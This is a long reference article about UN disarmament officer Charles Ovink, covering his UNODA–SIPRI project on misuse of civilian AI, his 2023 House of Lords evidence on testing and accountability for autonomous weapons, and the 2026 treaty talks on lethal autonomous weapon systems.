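# Charles Ovink on military AI, autonomous weapons and the misuse of civilian AI

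## Who Charles Ovink is and what he does at the UN

Charles Ovink is a political affairs officer in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that supports states in their work on disarmament and arms control. He works on the military use of artificial intelligence, above all in autonomous weapons, and on the misuse of AI that companies and universities developed for peaceful purposes. In March 2023 he gave evidence on autonomous weapons to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. Through his main project, which he has run since 2023 with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent research body, he tries to interest civilian AI researchers in the security consequences of their work.

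According to his staff biography on the website of UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security* project, Ovink took a master's degree at Waseda University in Tokyo. He concentrated on political security and on power transition, the study of how the international order changes when some states gain strength relative to others. He then worked as an associate political affairs officer at the UN Regional Centre for Peace and Disarmament in Asia and the Pacific, and as a programme manager at UNU-WIDER, the UN University's institute for development economics. He was also a consultant for the UN University and for an organisation called Creative Environmental Networks.

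At UNODA he now covers regional disarmament and science and technology. He also belongs to a research group on autonomy and AI in defence systems at the IEEE Standards Association, the standards-writing arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and has written for the institute's magazine, *IEEE Spectrum*. The standards and the magazine help him reach engineers, most of whom never read UN documents.

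### The basic concepts

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Vincent Boulanin, who directs SIPRI's work on AI governance and testified beside Ovink, gave much the same working definition to the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). As Ovink told the same hearing, states have not agreed on an official definition. Boulanin gave the Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1990s, as an example of a weapon close to what people worry about. It circles over an area, waits for an enemy radar to switch on, and destroys the radar.

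International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm proportionate to the military gain, and take precautions before and during an attack. Boulanin stressed to the committee that these duties fall on states and their human agents, never on the weapon.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state does not have to publish the result of this check, known as an Article 36 review.

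SIPRI's web edition of the 2025 report on civilian AI distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "dual-use". In the narrow sense, which arms control officials usually intend, it means technology with both civilian and military uses. In the broad sense, used in debates about technology and society, it covers anything with a good intended purpose and a possible harmful one that its makers did not intend. A camera drone that soldiers turn into a weapon fits both senses, while a voice-cloning program used to fake a politician's speech before an election fits only the broad one. Ovink's project requires the broad sense because it covers disinformation and cybercrime as well as weapons.

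### Speaking for an office that does not decide

UNODA describes its job as giving substantive and organizational support to the bodies in which states set norms, among them the UN General Assembly and its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. Its staff brief delegates, prepare meetings and bring people together. In 2025, for example, the office convened a series of discussions on military AI with money from South Korea. UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* (2025) presents them as a neutral setting where states could exchange views with researchers and industry. UNODA also supports the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. UNODA has no vote in any negotiation, so a ban on these weapons would have to come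 from the states themselves.

This affects how to read Ovink, who at the Lords hearing left the final decision to states but was willing to say which claims lacked evidence. Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the British armed forces, asked him why anyone should prohibit a fully autonomous weapon if testing had shown that its risk of breaking the law was acceptable. Ovink answered that, coming from the UN side, "I would be deferring to member states" on a total prohibition, but he doubted that anyone could show the risk was acceptable.

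Ovink began his evidence by telling the committee that he represented a disarmament office, which naturally focused on concerns about military AI. His testimony therefore covers risks much more than benefits, and it is not necessarily his full personal assessment of the technology. When he told the Lords that machines able to kill without human involvement should be illegal, he made clear that this was the UN Secretary-General's position.

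Different rules apply when Ovink signs as an author. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) state that the views are theirs alone and not the official view of SIPRI, UNODA or the EU. That lets Ovink recommend things to governments that he could hardly recommend on UNODA's behalf. But he wrote the report with Boulanin and Jules Palayer, a SIPRI researcher, and outsiders can't tell which of them drafted a given sentence. The report is good evidence of what Ovink is prepared to put his name to, but his own articles are a better guide to what he thinks independently of his co-authors.

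### The project with SIPRI

The project, Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security, grew out of earlier work in which UNODA and SIPRI observed that people who develop civilian AI are often unaware that others might misuse it in ways that threaten peace, and unsure what they could do about it. "Responsible innovation" means identifying, weighing and reducing the possible harms of research or a product while the work is under way. According to SIPRI's profile *Charles Ovink*, he leads this work for UNODA.

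The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) set aside €1,782,285.71 for 36 months of work, which UNODA would carry out with SIPRI's support. The project was meant for education and engagement. It was not to establish "any new standards, principles or regulation" or to address matters that belong to member states.

After three years of this work, Boulanin and colleagues concluded that the AI community's self-governance would not be enough and that governments had to step in. That conclusion is a little at odds with the restriction but doesn't breach it, because they were recommending rules, not making them, and wrote in their own names. It does suggest that the people who ran an education project came to think education alone was not enough.

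The plan had three audiences. As Ovink, in *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, describes it, the team worked with educators on teaching material for science and engineering degrees, trained students directly, and brought AI companies and professional bodies into discussions with governments. He lists these activities over the three years:

| Activity | Number | Main participants |
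| --- | --- | --- |
| Thematic dialogues | 7 | Experts from government, academia and industry |
| Public panel discussions | 2 | Open audience |
| Closed industry roundtables | 6 | Companies, from leading AI developers to small firms |
| In-person workshops | 5 | Graduate students in AI and related subjects |
| Faculty roundtables | 4 | Professors and lecturers in science and engineering |
| Dissemination briefings | 3 | Diplomats and conference audiences |
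| Podcast episodes | 10 | General audience |
| Blog posts | 10 | General audience |

The team also produced a practical handbook, launched in July 2025, and the November 2025 report. Boulanin and colleagues say more than 200 experts contributed at some stage.

### A workshop in Tallinn

The project includes workshops for students. On 14 and 15 February 2024, UNODA and SIPRI held one in Tallinn, Estonia, with Tallinn University of Technology as a partner. The 18 young AI practitioners who attended came from 13 countries: China, Egypt, Estonia, Greece, India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, Lithuania, the Philippines, Romania, Singapore and Türkiye.

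UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), a page that collects the project's news, describes the programme. It began with seminars and live polls on responsible AI, how people misuse civilian systems, and which international bodies deal with the problem. Participants then did scenario-based exercises in which a red team, playing the adversary, looked for ways to use a harmless system for harm and a blue team looked for ways to stop it. The method suits this audience because engineers already look for ways a design can fail, and the exercises have them also consider how an intelligent person could make it fail on purpose. Participants also worked through their own risk assessments and challenged each other's.

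The organisers advertised a later two-day workshop in Brussels as requiring no prior knowledge of AI ethics or international security and no outside work, and they offered to cover travel and accommodation for students from elsewhere. They chose applicants based on motivation and diversity of region, gender, discipline and career plans.

The first workshop, in Malmö in November 2023, had 24 participants from 17 countries, and a third, in Lisbon in June 2024, had 18 from 11. Together with Tallinn, that makes 60 people. If the remaining two workshops were of similar size, the project trained about a hundred students in three years, a tiny fraction of all AI researchers. Ovink and his partners knew this. They wanted the students to learn enough to train others, and they wrote the handbook so that lecturers could use it without a UN official in the room. The project's value depends on whether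 either of these things is happening on any scale, which can't be judged from the number of events and attendees.

Ovink writes that in 2024 the work with AI doctoral students alone brought together participants from 54 states on five continents. That figure needs care because the Tallinn and Lisbon workshops account for only 21 countries between them. Most of the 54 would have had to come from the Brussels workshop, scheduled for November 2024, unless he counted participants more broadly.

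In October 2025 UNODA asked the EU to extend the project without additional funding, citing, among other reasons, the growing difficulty of getting visas for participants from the Global South. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) extended the project in December from 36 months to 39, until 31 March 2026. UNODA planned to use some of the extra time for an event in the Global South. It is not clear from the public record whether that event took place.

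### Talks, panels and a podcast

Ovink appears in public more often as a host than as an advocate. A typical example is the podcast *Responsible AI for Peace*, which SIPRI announced in autumn 2023, after a first two-day online dialogue with 15 experts that September. In the opening episode, he and Boulanin explained how the misuse of civilian AI can endanger peace. After that, they mostly interviewed a broad range of guests. UNODA's episode list includes the linguist Emily Bender, on the hype around generative AI and what language models cannot do; Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, on how his company tries to detect dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models before they cause severe harm; and Brendan Schulman of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, on his company's pledge not to weaponize its general-purpose robots. The episodes carried a disclaimer, similar to the report's, that the views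 are those of the hosts or guests.

On 18 October 2024 he moderated a panel for more than 60 people on the margins of the General Assembly's First Committee. He asked the speakers how civilian AI affects international peace and security, what governance already exists, and how to connect its separate parts. Only the panellists' arguments are on record. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, said that companies were ready to take part in responsible practice. Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory argued against the idea that innovation is fragile, or good in itself, and called for robust regulatory standards.

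Ovink's own views are easier to find in the account of the AI for Good summit, an annual UN conference in Geneva, where he spoke to more than 200 people in July 2025. He, Palayer and Vivianne Manlai of the Talos Network argued that AI practitioners can reduce the risk of misuse while a system is still in development, and that change has to start with how universities train them. This emphasis on reaching engineers before they start work is consistent with what he had told the Lords two years earlier, that companies often divide engineering work into compartments, so fairly junior people make choices whose military consequences they can't see.

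That autumn he took the message to technical audiences. In Seoul on 27 September he joined a session at the Conference on Robot Learning, hosted by Google DeepMind and Seoul National University, on the responsible development of large AI models for robots. On 13 October he met researchers at Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, which has long worked on arms control. UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025) gives the themes of both meetings, which included risk management and responsible practice, but does not detail his remarks.

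Ovink's latest appearance that is easy to trace was at Princeton. No talk or panel of his from 2026 has been found, nor any sign that he has changed posts.

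## Whether an autonomous weapon can be tested and someone held accountable

Ovink set out his views on autonomous weapons most fully before the Lords committee on 30 March 2023. He testified alongside Boulanin and Yasmin Afina, a research associate at the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, and the three agreed on most things. The sharpest exchange of the morning was between Ovink and Lord Houghton, about whether anybody can know in advance how an autonomous weapon will behave.

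### Why passing a test may prove little

In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Ovink said nobody had yet demonstrated supporters' claim that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than existing ones and kill fewer bystanders. He called testing, evaluation, verification and validation essential before deployment. This is the work of showing that a system meets its specification and does what its users need in real conditions. But he said it was not clear that any proven method existed for "non-deterministic" systems, meaning less predictable and more adaptable ones.

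He gave several reasons. The same test, run twice, may produce different results. Soldiers use a weapon in a different environment from the one in which engineers tested it, which can cause unplanned behaviour. The data or algorithms may change after deployment, so earlier test results may no longer apply. An enemy will also try to fool the system. In a note he added after the hearing, Ovink explained that he meant inputs that look normal to a person but that a machine-learning model misclassifies.

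He also added in writing that armed forces have much smaller and narrower datasets than civilian developers do, and that a model trained on an army's own past operations may learn patterns that hold only for those conflicts. To take an invented example, a model trained to spot hostile vehicles in one desert campaign may rely mostly on features of that desert.

Lord Grocott wondered whether any of this was specific to AI. He said a bayonet either works or it doesn't, and one that bends is not much use. Afina granted that reliability was partly an old question. Ovink answered that a bayonet can fail in only a narrow range of ways, which the person holding it can anticipate and react to, whereas a self-driving car may completely misread a stop sign because of a few stickers. Stickers on stop signs are usually given as an example of a deliberate attack, but Ovink used them to show that small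 changes can cause failures even when nobody intends harm. Weapon designers also have to plan for deliberate attacks by an enemy.

Of these reasons, the gap between the test range and the battlefield is the hardest to answer. Varying results are not a serious obstacle in themselves, since drug trials also give varying results and researchers deal with this by running more trials. Boulanin had a partial answer to the problem of change after deployment. He distinguished a weapon that adapts within its programming, for example to the weather, from one that keeps changing its own parameters. The second kind would need a new legal review, and he expected that armed forces would instead wait until after a mission to upload what a system had learned, then retest it before using it again.

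### What 30,000 clean trials would show

A calculation of the scale of the problem may help here. It is an illustration added for this reference, not one that Ovink or any other witness gave. Suppose a defence ministry will accept a weapon only if it attacks the wrong target in fewer than 1 in 10,000 engagements. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, the ministry needs enough trials that a weapon exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

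(1 − 0.0001)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The ministry would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. At ten live trials a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years, so in practice most would have to be simulations.

The result also depends on the trials resembling real use. Suppose that 1 real engagement in 100 involves a situation the testers never thought of, and that the weapon gets half of those wrong. Its true failure rate is then at least 1 in 200, fifty times the limit, but the 30,000 clean trials would not have revealed this. More trials of the same kind would make the ministry more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

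Ovink made the same point to the committee without calculations. He said the test environment for civilian AI can be very similar to the one where people will use it. He asked members what test environment could satisfy them that an autonomous weapon would behave the same way in war.

### Lord Houghton's question

Houghton had asked the witnesses to be "not cautionary but very positive". He thought the committee already knew enough about ethics and law, but still had to work out how to comply with them while keeping the benefits of AI. He suggested three routes, none of which needed new law. States could ban particular systems that are unlawful or that rely on a "black box", meaning technology that even its developers can't understand. They could put technical limits on autonomy, so that a human enters the chain at some point. Or they could tighten armies' existing rules, such as rules of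 engagement and targeting directives.

Then he asked why anyone should prohibit a fully autonomous weapon that had passed its tests and contained no black box. He described using such a weapon as a human delegating a decision to a machine.

Ovink said that this was "a very big 'if'", and that even if someone could demonstrate all of it, a human would still have to be accountable. Houghton answered that the accountable human would be the minister who had agreed to let this particular machine act in certain circumstances. Ovink accepted that the minister would be legally responsible for the consequences, and Houghton said that ministers already are whenever they authorise lethal force. Ovink then asked how far a person can answer for a machine's deviations if they don't understand them, or couldn't reasonably be expected to. Houghton said that a human is sometimes as likely as the machine to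 get it wrong.

*Proceed with caution*, an account of the hearing by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls Houghton's question "highly loaded" because it assumes a string of improbable conditions and treats the best case as normal. That is a little unfair to Houghton. A hypothetical like his is a good way to find out whether someone objects on principle or for lack of evidence, and it worked here. Ovink cited the Secretary-General's objection on principle, that such weapons are morally repugnant, but when Houghton pressed him, his own replies were mostly about what nobody had shown.

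Houghton had the stronger argument on legal responsibility, and Afina agreed that there will always be a human who is accountable. Ovink worries about whether it would be fair to hold that person responsible, a concern that depends heavily on his argument about testing. If a minister knew from good tests that a weapon would hit the wrong target once in 10,000 engagements, the minister could knowingly accept that risk, much as ministers now accept that some bombs miss. But nobody knows how large a risk the minister is accepting if the test results don't carry over to the battlefield.

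Part of Ovink's objection still applies even if the weapon's failure rate is known. The law requires precautions in each attack, and a commander who knows this rate may still not know when the weapon will fail.

### The case for using the machine

Houghton's remark about human error matters because if soldiers make more mistakes than a machine would, more people will die if the machine isn't used. Afina went further, saying that some situations require such speed that the limits of human thinking may make it harder to obey the law than using the machine would. She thought the question was in which contexts the benefits of AI outweigh its risks.

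Boulanin listed the benefits that military planners usually claim for autonomous weapons. They could react faster than people in air defence, and could operate where an enemy blocks communications or where sending a crewed aircraft is too dangerous. They don't get tired, bored, hungry or afraid. They might be more precise than unguided artillery shells, which would allow smaller payloads, and large numbers of them could coordinate their movements. At a later session, in June 2023, a witness told the House of Lords committee that it should be possible to describe what a weapon can and can't do clearly enough for commanders to use it with a very low, but not zero, probability of error.

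All this makes the benefits plausible but doesn't show that they exist. To show that, someone would have to measure human error rates as well as those of machines. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, an article from 2024, adds that the two rates can't be compared directly, because reliability depends on who is using a system and where. The useful comparison is between people with autonomous weapons and people with ordinary ones. Nobody at the March hearing cited a study that had made this comparison.

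Boulanin's best reply to the testing problem was that armed forces can limit how a weapon is used. They can restrict the types of target it may attack, or let it circle for ten minutes instead of three hours. They can put up fences and issue warnings to keep civilians out of an area, and they can have someone watching who can intervene. Limits on target, time and area also reduce the number of situations the weapon might meet, so testers have fewer to cover.

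Ovink accepted part of this. Boulanin had mentioned Phalanx, a system that defends ships against incoming missiles and aircraft and that a crew can switch to an autonomous mode. Ovink called it relatively uncontroversial because it is meant for use at sea, where there shouldn't really be any civilians. So his testing argument is strongest against weapons that have to pick out targets among civilians, and much weaker against a gun that shoots at missiles over open water.

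Keeping a person in charge of an autonomous weapon is hard. Boulanin explained that people speak of "meaningful" human control because having a person merely supervise may not be enough, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever a machine suggests. Afina described one company's solution, a pop-up that freezes the targeting software until the operator confirms that the target is lawful, but this can't guarantee that the operator has thought about it. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, 2025) points out that the parts of a weapon depend on each other in such indirect ways that it is difficult to say when the whole stops being under human control.

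### Faster decisions between nuclear powers

Ovink also told the committee that AI can give leaders faster analysis in a crisis, but may shorten the time they have to decide and so increase tension and misunderstanding. Better testing would not remove this risk, which especially worried his office in relations between states with nuclear weapons. He added that it can be difficult to attribute an AI system's actions. A government that can't tell who launched an attack, or whether anyone meant to, may retaliate against the wrong state or mistake a malfunction for an act of war.

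An autonomous weapon could pass every test and still make a crisis worse. If two reliable systems respond to each other within seconds, neither government has time to contact the other.

Among the other witnesses, Afina named speed as the main advantage of military AI, including in nuclear decisions, though she acknowledged the risks Ovink had described. Boulanin said that states might take on riskier operations if they thought nobody could trace a robot back to them, but he considered this a problem with robots in general. He also pointed out that armed forces don't always want more autonomy. Early loitering munitions, the class of weapon that includes the Harpy, were designed to be fully autonomous, while newer versions let an operator steer them and abort the mission.

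None of the three described a case in which AI had caused an escalation. The mechanism is plausible, but it received much less support at the hearing than the doubts about testing did.

### Work on testing since 2025

Ovink said in 2023 that proven methods were lacking, but engineers now have more guidance. In September 2025 the US Department of Defense (2025) completed a guidebook on testing autonomous systems during development. It recommends extensive simulation, deliberate attempts to defeat the system, and testing that continues as the system changes. It also includes runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors the system while it operates and steps in if it leaves safe limits. These methods address several of the problems that Ovink listed. But the guidebook refers to "emerging best practices", and recommending a method does not prove that it predicts what a weapon will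 do in combat.

The best later evidence for Ovink's view comes from Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether these could support claims about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They found that established methods rest on eight assumptions about the system under test, grouped under four headings: that people can specify it, that it is stable, that it can be put together from parts, and that people can supervise it. They concluded that test results for agentic systems may satisfy the required process but "do not warrant the inference from tested to fielded behavior".

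That is very close to what Ovink told the Lords three years earlier, and it is based on a much broader survey of methods. It concerns software for directing forces, so it doesn't settle the question for every weapon, least of all simple ones like Phalanx. Richard and colleagues also propose that, when the evidence can't be obtained, an approval should expire under set conditions and someone should be assigned responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. This would partly answer Ovink's question about fairness, because that person would know beforehand that they were accepting an unknown risk.

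Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo went further than Ovink when she argued before the House of Lords committee that unpredictability is intrinsic to the technology and that better knowledge of the systems will not overcome it. Ovink claimed only that nobody had solved the problem, which is easier to defend and leaves him free to change his mind.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a trend of armed forces fielding undertested AI systems, and cites the Israeli military's use of AI to recommend targets in Gaza as an example. The Israeli systems advise people and do not attack on their own, but the example suggests that a sound argument about testing has little effect unless somebody with authority insists on the tests.

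### "Proceed with Caution" and the government's reply

The Lords committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, after hearing 35 witnesses. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) sets out the committee's conclusions alongside ministers' answers. The committee's view on testing was close to Ovink's: it found that testing autonomous weapons against every scenario they might meet is extremely challenging and "may be impossible". It wanted only sufficiently reliable and predictable systems to enter service, and asked the government to develop standards for testing them, but it did not conclude that nobody should use such weapons. It also took up Houghton's point about human error, recommending that the government compare autonomous weapons with fallible, human-operated ones.

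The UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the House of Lords committee's own summary, warns in a passage on nuclear weapons that compressed time for decisions "may lead to increased tensions, miscommunication, and misunderstanding", almost exactly as Ovink had put it in March. The summary names no witness for the point, and evidence on shortened decision times also came up when the committee examined nuclear weapons. The similarity suggests, but doesn't prove, that his evidence had some influence.

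The government replied in February 2024 that the Ministry of Defence already had "robust and effective processes" for making sure new military capabilities work as intended. It agreed to review these processes and update them where necessary. It also acknowledged that the model may need retraining and retesting if soldiers change where or how they use a system, which concedes much of what Ovink had said. But it did not describe any test that would close the gap between trials and combat.

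The committee had also asked for thresholds that would trigger a new Article 36 review when a weapon continues to learn after deployment. The government said another review would be appropriate after a material change to a weapon, but it set no threshold.

The two sides were closer on human control. The government agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine and promised human involvement throughout a system's life, in a form that depends on context. A battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city, much as Ovink and Boulanin had suggested when discussing Phalanx.

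When peers debated the report on 19 April 2024, Houghton declared advisory roles with three companies interested in AI for defence, then gave his personal view. According to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), he complained that some witnesses had turned a practical problem of battlefield management into a hugely complicated ethical one. He said humans would nearly always decide on lethal force where any legal or ethical constraint applied. The Earl of Minto, replying for the Ministry of Defence, said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. On that account, Britain does not plan to build the weapon Houghton 
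asked Ovink about.

The ministry's current guidance on AI is Joint Service Publication 936. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, reports criticism that the guidance gives too little attention to protecting civilians and contains little information about whom the ministry consulted.

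## What rules Ovink favours and how far the UN has got

Much of what Ovink told the Lords about rules for autonomous weapons described where states seemed to be converging, as one would expect from an official whose office supports their talks. His firmest position was that rules on AI have to be universal. Since 2023 states have adopted wording close to some of what he described, but they have not agreed to make any of it binding.

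### Defining the weapon

Lord Grocott asked the witnesses for a brief definition of autonomous weapons. According to the House of Lords transcript, Ovink replied that states were still debating whether they needed a definition or whether a looser characterisation would do. They seemed to agree that any description should centre on autonomy and human control, and that it should be technology-neutral so that it would also cover future weapons. Ovink was cautious about anything more rigid because ideas of what counts as AI keep changing. Not long ago, a program that reliably beat people at chess would have qualified. He added that writing a rigid definition into national law could later prevent a country from joining an international agreement.

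He cited the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, saying that as far as he knew it does not define a nuclear weapon and does not need to. He was right that the treaty does not define the weapon, though it does define a nuclear-weapon state, as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments had little trouble recognising a nuclear weapon. The drafters also covered "other nuclear explosive devices" to avoid arguments over explosives meant for peaceful uses such as digging canals.

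Autonomy is harder to recognise because it comes in degrees. Two governments could promise to ban autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether Phalanx, with its optional autonomous mode, is one. As with nuclear weapons, states can conclude a treaty without a definition, but they would probably need at least a rough one to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons.

States did eventually agree on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. In 2023 they asked the Group of Governmental Experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) quotes the mandate. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The characterisation, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari discusses in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous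 Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It names no particular technology and depends on what the system does without a human, much as Ovink had described.

Sari thinks the agreement hides a dispute. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated". That excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final version requires only that the components operate together. In a network where any of several sensors might find a target and any of several launchers might hit it, it isn't always possible to say beforehand which machines make up the weapon. States might then have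 to carry out Article 36 reviews of equipment that isn't a weapon.

The group's chair said the new words meant the same as the old ones. If Sari is right, states have put off part of the argument about definition until they try to write binding rules.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Under what diplomats call the two-tier approach, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law and strictly regulate all others. Ovink told the Lords there was "a growing understanding" that states should do this. He said the regulations could limit what a weapon may attack and where soldiers may use it. It was still an open question whether the regulations should take the form of a treaty.

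The ban that Secretary-General António Guterres has called for sounds stricter. Ovink explained that it would cover weapons that attack without any control or oversight by a human operator. If such a weapon could be used lawfully, for example against warships in an empty stretch of sea, Guterres would ban it, while the two-tier approach would only regulate it. Ovink did not discuss this difference, and in one answer he combined the two tests, saying that states should prohibit weapons that both lack human control and can't be used lawfully.

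Another weakness of the first tier is that using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants a treaty to do more than "merely restate" existing rules. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepted the group's July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is very likely to be a lawful target whenever the weapon finds it, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon.

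Earlier drafts included this second restriction, but it was gone by July. It was the kind of limit on targets that Ovink had mentioned, so the regulatory half of the approach had lost some of its content before the final session.

More text was cut in the last week. On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained why he had deleted a whole paragraph. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Switzerland said it would judge the text partly by whether it kept clear prohibitions for some systems and effective regulation for others, and on a first reading thought it did.

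Diplomats met again the following week to prepare for the convention's review conference in November. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, France says the adopted report confirms the approach of prohibitions plus regulations, but Austria complains that a few delegations demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs disappeared. Ovink was right that states would converge on two tiers, but they have agreed on much less about what each should contain.

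### Whether existing law is enough

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, asked whether humanitarian law was enough to govern the use of autonomous weapons. Ovink said the law already applied to them in full, and that the question was how to put it into practice. He cited the Martens clause, a principle from 1899 that gives civilians and combatants some protection based on the public conscience, even where no explicit rule exists. He also wanted states to share good practice in their Article 36 reviews, and asked what should happen if a review could not establish whether a weapon complied.

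That last question connects the law with his doubts about testing. If an armed force must be able to limit a weapon's effects but cannot learn from tests what they will be, existing law may already forbid many uses of the weapon. According to the ICRC, the July draft prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires, and it called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". These provisions address the gap between test and battlefield that Ovink had described in 2023, though there is no evidence that his testimony influenced them. On 3 September, in den Bosch softened a related paragraph to require only that understanding be possible, on the grounds that it is difficult to ensure.

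Yasmin Afina was warier of new law. She told the committee that calling the law insufficient would imply that it had gaps, which people might then exploit. She thought the existing rules were general enough to cover even futuristic weapons but needed a lot of clarification. She also thought a treaty would be "incredibly difficult" to reach in the current geopolitical climate, and was open to a mixture of binding and non-binding instruments. Vincent Boulanin, discussing AI more generally, preferred to agree high-level principles first and then check each technology against them, because rules written for one technology quickly go out of date.

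Ovink's position was close to both. He never told the committee that the law was insufficient, and he left open what form new rules should take. The Secretary-General's call for a ban went further than Ovink's legal argument, which could also support clearer guidance on existing rules.

Some governments think existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons could help armed forces comply with humanitarian law, and that each state should decide for itself how to maintain human control. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply. These governments have a reasonable point, because the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and a badly drafted ban might outlaw a weapon that would spare civilians.

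But under existing law, each state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result. Austria warned at the same meeting of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Two armies could apply very different testing standards, both declare their weapons lawful, and have no way to check each other's claims. This seems the best reason for common rules. Ovink's question about failed reviews leads towards this argument, although he did not make it himself.

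### Rules that bind everyone

In the week of the hearing, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked how any international agreement on a pause could be viable. Ovink said his answer was "almost an advertisement for the UN". The letter concerned systems like ChatGPT and did not call for armies to pause any work, but Ovink pointed out that such technology can also have military uses.

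He then argued that private companies develop much of AI and it is fairly easy to acquire, so nothing really stops anyone from working on it or buying the results. A rule that binds only some countries therefore leaves everyone else free to keep developing or buying it. He said even an agreement among all states would achieve little unless they meaningfully involved companies, academia and civil society and restricted access by armed groups, which tend to misuse civilian products. Later he added that a company may have its servers in one country and collect its data in another, so no single government has authority over all of it.

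Afina said she agreed, but added that while anyone can do AI research on their own computer, only a handful of companies have the computing power for highly advanced work. If she is right, the argument is weaker, because the few governments with authority over those companies could restrict the most powerful systems without waiting for the rest of the world. Ovink's reasoning works better for cheap technology. Boulanin had warned that terrorists might build simple autonomous weapons from commercial parts, and no small group of governments could control the supply of those parts. A treaty would not bind the terrorists either, which makes the companies that sell the parts important.

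Ovink called universal arrangements the "only way to ensure effective governance", but the history of landmines suggests that this is too strong. When talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to produce a ban in the 1990s, willing states negotiated one elsewhere. Most countries joined the resulting 1997 treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. A partial treaty can therefore achieve a good deal, but members may leave if they face a rival that never joined.

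Insisting on universality also gives reluctant states a way to delay. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At the September meeting, South Africa, South Korea and India warned against splitting the talks between different forums. Russia also said moving them elsewhere would be counterproductive, but it opposed new restrictions in the existing forum.

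### The 2026 deadline and the November decision

Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026, and support for one grew as the date approached. In 2025 the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, called on the convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 156 states behind the resolution. Automated Decision Research reports that the number of states ready to negotiate from the group's text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

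The General Assembly had meanwhile taken up military AI as a whole, including software that suggests targets or advises commanders. A resolution of December 2024 asked the Secretary-General for a report, and another a year later led to an informal exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, which Ovink's office organised. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, and reached no consensus. The United States stayed away, and Russia rejected any binding measure. Many participants warned, as Ovink had in 2023, that AI leaves less time for human judgement and raises the risk of escalation, but the discussion did not establish how large that risk is.

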